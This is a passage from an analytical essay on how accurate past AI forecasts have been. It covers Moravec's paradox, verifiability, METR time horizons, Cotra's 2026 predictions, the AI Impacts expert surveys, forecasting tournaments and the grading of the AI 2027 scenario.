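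In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one in his 2032 prediction, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not count his prediction as wrong, because people were helping the cars remotely and Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where to stop. His objection is fair if the question is whether software can drive without help, but for a passenger, or a taxi driver worried about his job, the service had arrived and Brooks had been far too pessimistic.

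His forecast that Waymo will not reach 50 cities by the end of 2027 will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than he expected. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year, which meant it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. It had reached 15 by October, and now needs to grow a little more than threefold. Waymo lists another 15 as coming next, which would bring it to 30.

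If "driving" means a demonstration in traffic, computers managed it by 2007, and Levy and Murnane's doubts look the most mistaken. If it means a taxi service in part of a city, Thrun and Pratt did well. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in October 2020, ten years after Thrun had predicted a wait of more than eight years. Its San Francisco service was running within the five to ten years that Pratt had predicted. By that standard, some of the executives were only a few years too early, although they had promised much more than a service in a few cities.

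If it means driving anywhere, in any weather and without help, no company claims to have done it. By that definition, Musk's deadlines were badly wrong and Brooks's caution was right. Levy and Murnane also look better, because they had made an exception for highly structured situations, and Waymo still decides which streets its cars may use.

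## Can anyone tell which abilities AI will acquire first?

Forecasters who can't predict when AI will gain an ability may still be able to predict which abilities it will gain first. That would help a government decide which defences to build first. Researchers have offered four main explanations for the order. Evolution may have made some human skills much harder to copy than others. AI may improve fastest where a computer can check its answers, or where it has plenty of human examples to learn from. Or it may manage short tasks before long ones.

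### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, quotes his explanation that perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are much better at seeing than at reasoning, which is why seeing feels effortless and reasoning feels hard.

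Moravec quantified this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. From 1960 to 1990, the computers that AI researchers used ran about a million instructions a second, a thousand times too few to match one retina. Moravec estimated that people calculate at less than one instruction a second, so the same computers were more than a million times as fast as a person at arithmetic.

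In 1998, Hans Moravec compared improving computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048. The order has held up well so far. AI was proving important new theorems in 2026, but robots still can't do general housework.

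His dates for robots were much worse. In the preface to his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he admitted that household robots were the "one big exception" to the success of his near-term projections from 1988. He then predicted multipurpose robots by 2010, which was also too early, even though he is the person best known for explaining why robots are hard to build.

Chess is also weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation than it seems. Moravec pointed out that chess was so prestigious that computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines. By his estimate, Deep Blue's chess chips were equivalent to a computer running three trillion instructions a second, thousands of times more than most AI researchers had. Computer vision might not have lagged so far behind chess if vision researchers had had the same hardware.

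### A fair sample of tasks

Many people state the paradox more broadly, as the claim that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI, and vice versa. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026 that nobody has tested this on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, such as noughts and crosses, or that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices.

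Leaving out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, can create a false pattern. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Whether a task is hard for people then doesn't help predict whether it is hard for machines. But if researchers discuss only the 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task they discuss will be hard for one and easy for the other.

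Some of Narayanan's readers replied, in the comments on AI as Normal Technology, that the paradox was never meant to cover every task. One argued that it compares abstractions with physical reality, since 32 bytes can record a chess position but even billions of gigabytes could not fully describe the physical state of a flower. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a forum post that had made the same criticism as Narayanan, also accepted that the original observation was useful. The reply works, but it leaves a much narrower theory that is of little use for predicting whether AI will write essays before it draws pictures.

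Narayanan also gives a counterexample to the narrower claim. Computers became much better at recognising objects around 2012, long before they could reason well in open-ended fields such as law. He notes that the main ideas behind this breakthrough dated from the 1980s, but researchers had to wait for suitable chips. That is roughly what Moravec's calculation implied. The example refutes the belief that perception must come last, but not the claim that it needs a lot of computing power.

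Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried to make the evolutionary explanation more precise. He argued that a skill is hard for AI to copy if it is old and mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, because natural selection then had the time and pressure to perfect it. Such skills should vary little between people. If the best person far outperforms the median person after equal training, that is therefore a sign that AI will master the task early.

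On this basis Erdil predicted that AI would take over abstract mathematics, software engineering, digital art and parts of management before car repair, plumbing and surgery. Mathematics and software have gone as he expected. But he was writing on 27 December 2024, about a week after OpenAI announced o3, a model far better at hard mathematics than any before it, so part of his forecast was already visible in the news. His prediction about management also fits badly with Moravec's landscape, which puts social interaction on one of the peaks, even though both men started from the same evolutionary idea.

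### Answers a computer can check

AI developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes successful approaches more likely. This requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries. In 5,000 tries, it has a better than 99% chance of at least one success to learn from. A computer that checks each answer in a second would finish in under an hour and a half, while a human expert who needs ten minutes for each would take more than 800 hours.

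Jason Wei, who helped to create OpenAI's first reasoning model, turned this into a rule in July 2025. According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI is easiest to train on tasks that meet five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
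5. Solutions can be better or worse, not only right or wrong.

In *Verifiability*, written that November, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put more weight on practice. The system must be able to start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for success. Planning a wedding would be very poor training by this standard, because it takes months and the same wedding can't be repeated with a different caterer to compare the results.

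Wei's rule implies that essays should be difficult for AI, since checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Many scientific hypotheses are even harder to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

As evidence, Wei pointed out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This has the same weakness as the evidence for Moravec's paradox. Researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to check, as Wei noted, so benchmarks include few of the tasks that could show whether AI also does well when answers are hard to check. He also made the bolder prediction that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. But if a problem is still open by then, he could say it was unsolvable.

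The rule is also little help in predicting which of several equally easy-to-check tasks AI will master first. A computer can determine who has won a game of Go as reliably as a game of chess, but AI beat the best Go players almost 20 years after it beat the best chess players.

Checking also matters after training. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating a task requires AI output that is cheap to produce and that people can afford to verify. For example, a couple who had to check every wedding booking their AI agent made would save little effort by using it.

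### Human examples

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written, and image generators learn from captioned pictures. This suggests that AI will do well wherever people have left a large record of their work, even if no computer can score the results. Karpathy calls such imitation weaker than practice with automatic rewards, but it was enough to produce fluent essays.

Translation helps to separate how easy a task is to check from how much data there is to learn it from. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, a blog post about a talk by Wei, reports his example of AI that excels at competition mathematics but struggles to translate Tlingit, a language of Alaska and north-western Canada. The post attributes this to how easy each task is to check. But for someone who knows the language, a translation from Tlingit is not obviously harder to check than one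 from French. A simpler explanation is that there is far less Tlingit text to learn from.

Household robots lack training data for a similar reason. People have published billions of sentences, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press while emptying a dishwasher.

However, a shortage of examples may not last. Erdil expected developers to get around the shortage of good data on mathematical research by paying people to produce more and by having computers generate it. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without any human games. To predict which task AI will master next, a forecaster would have to know which shortages developers can fix cheaply, and they can't tell this from the number of existing examples.

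### Short tasks before long ones

A long task gives an AI system more chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete the 100-step task 90% of the time.

*BRIDGE* (2026) traces the idea of measuring AI by the length of human tasks to Ngo in 2023. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, turned it into the time horizon. It timed software engineers on most of its 228 tasks, used experts' estimates for the rest, and then gave the tasks to AI systems. In METR's original method, the chance p that a system completes a task taking a person time t follows

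log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the system's ability and β is how sharply success falls with length. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On METR's tasks this was true overall, but difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

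Outside software, a task's length seems to affect AI's chance of success much less. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI answers to about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from across the American economy. Their results imply that if AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length, it succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. The relationship between length and success that they calculated from METR's data would imply about 34%.

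Task length was also a poor guide to how AI's performance differed between occupations. Computer and mathematical tasks took people twice as long as legal tasks on average, but 56% of AI's answers to them were acceptable without edits, compared with 50% for legal tasks.

Their method probably understates the problem with long projects, because each prompt contained all the necessary information and the models answered once, in at most 700 words. A real project may involve weeks of messages, changed plans and missing files. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether the time humans take on benchmark tasks carries over to messier work.

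### Seven tasks

None of these writers ranked the same set of tasks, so the table applies their ideas roughly. "Early" and "late" are relative to the other tasks in the table.

| Task | When AI managed it | Evolution | Checking and practice | Human examples | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship chess | 1997 | Early | Early | Early | Middle |
| Image recognition | 2010s | Late | Early, once people have labelled the images | Early | Early |
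| Passable essays | Early 2020s | Middle | Late | Early | Middle |
| Passable illustration | Early 2020s | Unclear: it needs vision, but software replaces the hand | Late | Early | Middle |
| Olympiad mathematics, gold standard | 2025 | Early | Early | Middle | Middle |
| General housework by robot | Not yet | Late | Late: practice is slow and breaks things | Late | Early: most chores are short |
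| Planning a wedding | Not yet | Late | Late | Late: most of the work is in private messages | Late |

None of three simple rules correctly predicts the order in which AI has acquired abilities. The first is that AI finds the skills humans evolved most recently easiest. By that rule, olympiad mathematics should have come at about the same time as chess, but it came 28 years later, well after image recognition. The second is that AI first learns tasks it can practise and whose results are easy to check, which doesn't explain why it wrote and drew before it excelled at olympiad problems. The third, that AI learns short tasks first, is least accurate for housework. Emptying a dishwasher takes a person less time than writing an essay, but AI learned to write essays first.

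The theory that AI first acquires the abilities for which many human examples exist fits the table best, but partly by luck. It fits chess because masters had left plenty of recorded games, yet Deep Blue won mainly by searching. The theory also doesn't easily explain how AI settled open mathematical questions in 2026, since there were no human solutions to copy.

Some of the disagreement may come from using different standards of performance. An AI system can become competent by copying people, and it can surpass them by practicing on tasks where its answers can be reliably checked. That would fit the fact that AI wrote passable essays early and became exceptional at mathematics later. But the results in the table were already known, and it is easy to combine two theories to fit known results.

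### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, provided a better test. On 14 January 2026, she published predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including ten tasks in five categories. In each category, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one she put at about 20%. She scored them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

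| Category | About 80% likely | By August | About 20% likely | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
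| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel as good as her favourites | Clearly not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

The mathematics paper was ambiguous because several people told Cotra that AI agents could find the results but could not explain them well enough to write the paper. Her January wording required a whole paper, but she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. The party was also unclear. Every component seemed to exist, but she had not seen anyone put them together, perhaps because doing so would take too much effort and money for a child's party. She was much surer about the wedding, because a company that could automate one would have a strong reason to sell the service.

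By August, AI had done or probably done three of her five likely tasks, and arguably one of the five unlikely ones. With more than four months left, this was compatible with her expectation that four likely tasks and one unlikely task would be done by the end of the year. Ten predictions are too few to say much more about her probabilities.

The order is more informative, mainly across categories, because within each category she deliberately made one task harder than the other. She gave the children's party four times the probability of the mathematics paper, but by August there was a stronger case that AI had succeeded at the paper. Mathematics had also surprised her in her forecasts for 2025, when she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The top score on FrontierMath jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made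 her prediction.

Cotra judged that mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, games and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. At that rate, the progress she expected in a year would take eight or nine months.

She cautioned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A clear specification often makes success easier to check, so her list probably had too many of the tasks on which AI improves fastest. The 30–50% figure may therefore overstate how far AI as a whole exceeded her expectations. But several people whose views she respected had told her in January that her predictions were probably too optimistic, so they should have been more surprised than she was.

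Because of these doubts, she did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme outcomes. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that a single system would outperform the leading human expert in every field.

### What forecasters knew beforehand

Moravec correctly predicted the broadest part of the order in which AI would acquire abilities. In 1998, when computers had proved very little of interest to mathematicians, he put theorem proving before hand-eye coordination. Erdil made a similar forecast in 2024 with much more evidence available.

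The detailed order in which AI acquired abilities was mostly a surprise. Moravec's landscape gave no reason to expect AI to write essays and draw pictures before it won an olympiad medal. The other three theories took their present form only in the 2020s, after AI had mastered chess and image recognition, so their ability to explain those achievements shows only that they can fit past results.

All four theories were available by January 2026, and Cotra still rated the party far more likely than the mathematics paper. Someone relying only on checkability would have been more inclined to put the mathematics first, because a computer can check a formal proof but not whether the children enjoyed the party. That is one good result for the checkability theory, although its supporters had not published probabilities of their own.

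How easily a result can be checked also suggests a rough order for dangerous discoveries. A computer can often test a proposed attack on a cipher within hours, while a new drug or pathogen has to be tested in living things. In 2025, a forecaster could have used that difference to predict that codebreaking would come first, but not how soon either kind of discovery would come.

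## How accurate have expert surveys and forecasting tournaments been?

Survey researchers and tournament organisers choose their questions and record everyone's answers before anyone knows the outcomes, which makes it harder for critics to pick out only the forecasters who were wrong. The record for AI now covers ten years. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would score on tests and how much money it would earn. But they have overestimated other things, and small changes in the wording of questions have moved their answers by decades.

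### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third survey as a rerun of the first two with almost identical questions. The first had 352 respondents and the second about 740, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from four more conferences and journals, and got 2,778 responses. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

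Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives response rates of 21% for the 2016 survey and 17% for the 2022 survey. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

AI Impacts asked when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so their published dates may not match any respondent's view.

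Asking people for a number of years and asking them for a probability should give the same results, but often it did not. In 2016, people who answered in years gave AI an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years. The think tank Rethink Priorities pointed out that people asked for the probability over the same ten years gave a median of 27.5%. In 2023, respondents who answered in years put an even chance of human-level AI 17 years away, while those who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

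An even bigger gap comes from two definitions of human-level AI. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the dates by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
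|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the predicted date for tasks, but it was 69 to 104 years later.

Grace and colleagues can't say why. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about a surgeon's work may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have predicted when employers would use the machines, although AI Impacts had told them to consider only feasibility. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

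Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers to the 2023 survey. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance that they would be able to do every occupation within 50 years. The median time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years because some respondents named very distant years.

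Adamczewski combined the two definitions into a single estimate, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that news reports and other summaries mostly used the earlier dates, for tasks, and left out the later ones. Any single date also hides wide disagreement. A quarter of the researchers put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Few of them seem to have realised this. When AI Impacts asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date for every task, only 10% answered "a lot".

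Alexander suggests that many respondents had never thought carefully about the question. They were experts on computer vision or robot arms, and had to come up with a date for human-level AI on the spot. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers take human-level AI seriously, but weak evidence for any particular date, because the answers depend so heavily on how the question is worded.

The researchers may also have overestimated the difficulty of work like their own. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automated. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), then jobs in the sciences (77). No one can score those answers yet, but software and mathematics are two of the fields where AI has since advanced fastest.

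### How the milestones turned out

The surveys also asked about much narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts could be checked by February 2023. Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 researchers on 32 milestones. It judged that AI had reached 10 of them, while the researchers' answers implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

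They therefore had the overall pace about right. But a person who gave every milestone the same 31% chance, because AI would reach 10 of the 32, would have scored

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21

which is no worse than the researchers did. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 10 was the right number. Still, someone who expected 9 successes and had no idea which they would be would have scored 0.22.

The researchers did have some idea of which milestones AI would reach sooner. When Rethink Priorities randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. That was only one shuffle, but the average over all possible shuffles, about 0.27, is still clearly worse than 0.21. The researchers were also too confident, which cancelled out what they gained from knowing something about the order. Rethink Priorities counted them as giving only a 10% chance to six milestones that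 AI then reached, four of which involved writing text or code. They gave about even odds to folding laundry and to three milestones in computer games, none of which AI reached.

The scoring method was slightly unfair to the experts. If their median answers gave a milestone a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten, Rethink Priorities counted their forecast at five and a half years as 10%, although their actual estimate for that point was probably a little higher. The score also depended on judgement. Rethink Priorities first calculated a score of 0.19, then changed its mind about two milestones after a reader objected. Alexander thought AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2023, but Rethink Priorities did not.

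Alexander also found no bias in the 2016 forecasts. By his count, six milestones had come before the researchers' median dates and six had come later or were overdue. The 2022 survey did much worse, with nine milestones coming early and none late.

That comparison is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no milestone could have been late yet. However, the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come that early.

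AI had reached some of the milestones before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a winner of the World Series of Poker. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect a program good enough to win that tournament until 2027. They also expected that it would take until 2025 for AI to write simple Python programs and sort unfamiliar objects into groups, but by Alexander's count it had done both in 2021.

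Perhaps the researchers assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so imagined a harder task. Alexander checked this explanation against five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. AI had not publicly reached them when the researchers answered, so these were not trick questions, but the researchers still expected them to take between four and ten years. By AI Impacts' definition, all five were probably already feasible at the time of the survey.

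Alexander's explanation is that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for how hard a task seems, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' dates would have moved six years later if they always gave the same wait, and not at all if they had learned nothing new and stuck to their original dates. The median change was three years. The 2016 researchers may therefore have done well partly because AI happened to improve at about the speed that people tend to guess. Alexander also found that the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

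ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their views about particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving by one year over the previous six years. But their dates for 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

### Do experienced forecasters do better?

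AI researchers get little practice at forecasting, so people who forecast regularly might beat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, compared regular forecasters with specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biology. All 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

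By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned major AI results. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each outcome, with the surprise in bits.

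| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, the superforecasters by a larger margin. But all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

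On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and this time the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year; the specialists had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

The specialists therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may have come partly from knowing more about AI, but specialists may also tend to be hopeful about their own field. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. Both groups did far better than a sample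 of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked in the bottom 3% of participants.

However, individual participants were no more accurate than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones. There is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for such questions, but it would have predicted the AI benchmarks very badly.

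The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about long-term dangers to trust, but it found almost no relationship between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. So far, the results give no reason to side with either the more worried or the less worried participants. Most of the questions were not about AI, so accuracy on them may also be a poor guide to who understands AI best.

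In an earlier series of contests, experienced forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. On one of them, MATH, the best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast.

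Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reported that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. He ranked himself about level with Metaculus, followed by the specialists in the 2022 tournament, the tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. The tournament's questions were about 2024, so he had to judge its participants partly by comparing their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

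In 2022 Steinhardt thought experts were even worse than ordinary forecasters at predicting AI progress, but he was relying on casual conversations. He suspected that the experts did better in 2023 partly because they wrote down numbers and had a small financial incentive to get them right. Experts who agree to make formal forecasts may also be better forecasters than most.

Steinhardt had published his reasons too, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had predicted most of the causes of the improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. His success is therefore better evidence of skill than Hsu's forecast for Go, which got the date right but assumed the wrong method.

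In a comment on Steinhardt's results, someone who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasters have had a better sense of how fast benchmark scores can rise. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. The research group Epoch AI helped analyse the 421 responses, mostly from people who heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or social media. Half the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they were far more confident of rapid progress than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

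| Quantity | When people answered | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
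| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench, and somewhat too low on OSWorld. The biggest benchmark error was on Cybench, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 points. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later.

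Respondents were much further off on revenue, even though they were forecasting only a year ahead, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Revenue then grew almost fivefold. Many respondents had expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

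AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, predicted faster progress than almost any other forecast. It described AI companies automating their own research and creating superintelligence by the end of 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about a year and a half.

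The figure depends on how one combines the predictions. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project prefers to average by category. Individual results varied widely. In the scenario, SWE-bench scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

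A mistake in one of the scenario's graphs also affects the grade. The time horizon for coding grew at 66% of the speed shown on the graph, but at 104% of the speed implied by the forecasters' model after they corrected the mistake. The forecasters also graded themselves, though they published the individual results and did not give themselves a flattering overall grade.

In 2025 members of the AI Futures Project pushed back their dates for advanced AI. Progress then moved closer to the project's scenario, and Todd reports a later estimate from the project that put it at 70–90% of the predicted pace. He points out that the scenario described what the forecasters considered the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast. Events falling a little behind the scenario would therefore not mean that their medians were too early.

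The Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys about what AI will be able to do, who will use it and what effects it will have. Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, a change in its answers is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds than a change between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. Only about 6% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

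The panel's short-term forecasts already look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

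In under three weeks, AI's measured performance had risen most of the way to the experts' year-end forecast. AI had not improved that quickly, because METR's scores rise in jumps when new results are published. Mythos existed before METR published its score, so the figure of 1.5 hours was already out of date when the panel used it. Figures in this field go out of date quickly, and the forecasters had started from an old one, as happened with revenue in the 2025 survey.

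The panel's revenue forecasts were also too low. Todd reports that its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters only slightly underestimated the use of AI at work. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

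Despite such misses, most panellists have not changed their long-term views much. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and asked them again nine months later. Level 8 meant that AI would be comparable in importance to electricity, and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started with lower expectations and moved nearly twice as far, which fits their record of underestimating AI by more than the experts did.

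### Were company leaders right after all?

In an October 2026 comparison, Todd ranks superforecasters and the public last because they underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. He thinks only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In his view, someone who had assumed that whatever these leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

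If a development takes 18 months instead of the predicted six, it has taken three times as long, which is a bigger relative error than AI 2027 made. But for a government preparing for a new danger, an extra year may matter less than the fact that some AI researchers' answers differed by decades.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is also harder to check than his verdict on the panel. Panellists recorded their numbers in advance, but anyone looking back at leaders' many statements has to choose which to count. Brooks's fixed list of predictions about self-driving cars avoided this problem, and the car executives did very badly on it. Leaders of AI companies may know more about their own products than car executives did, or they may have made bold promises about a technology that happened to advance quickly.

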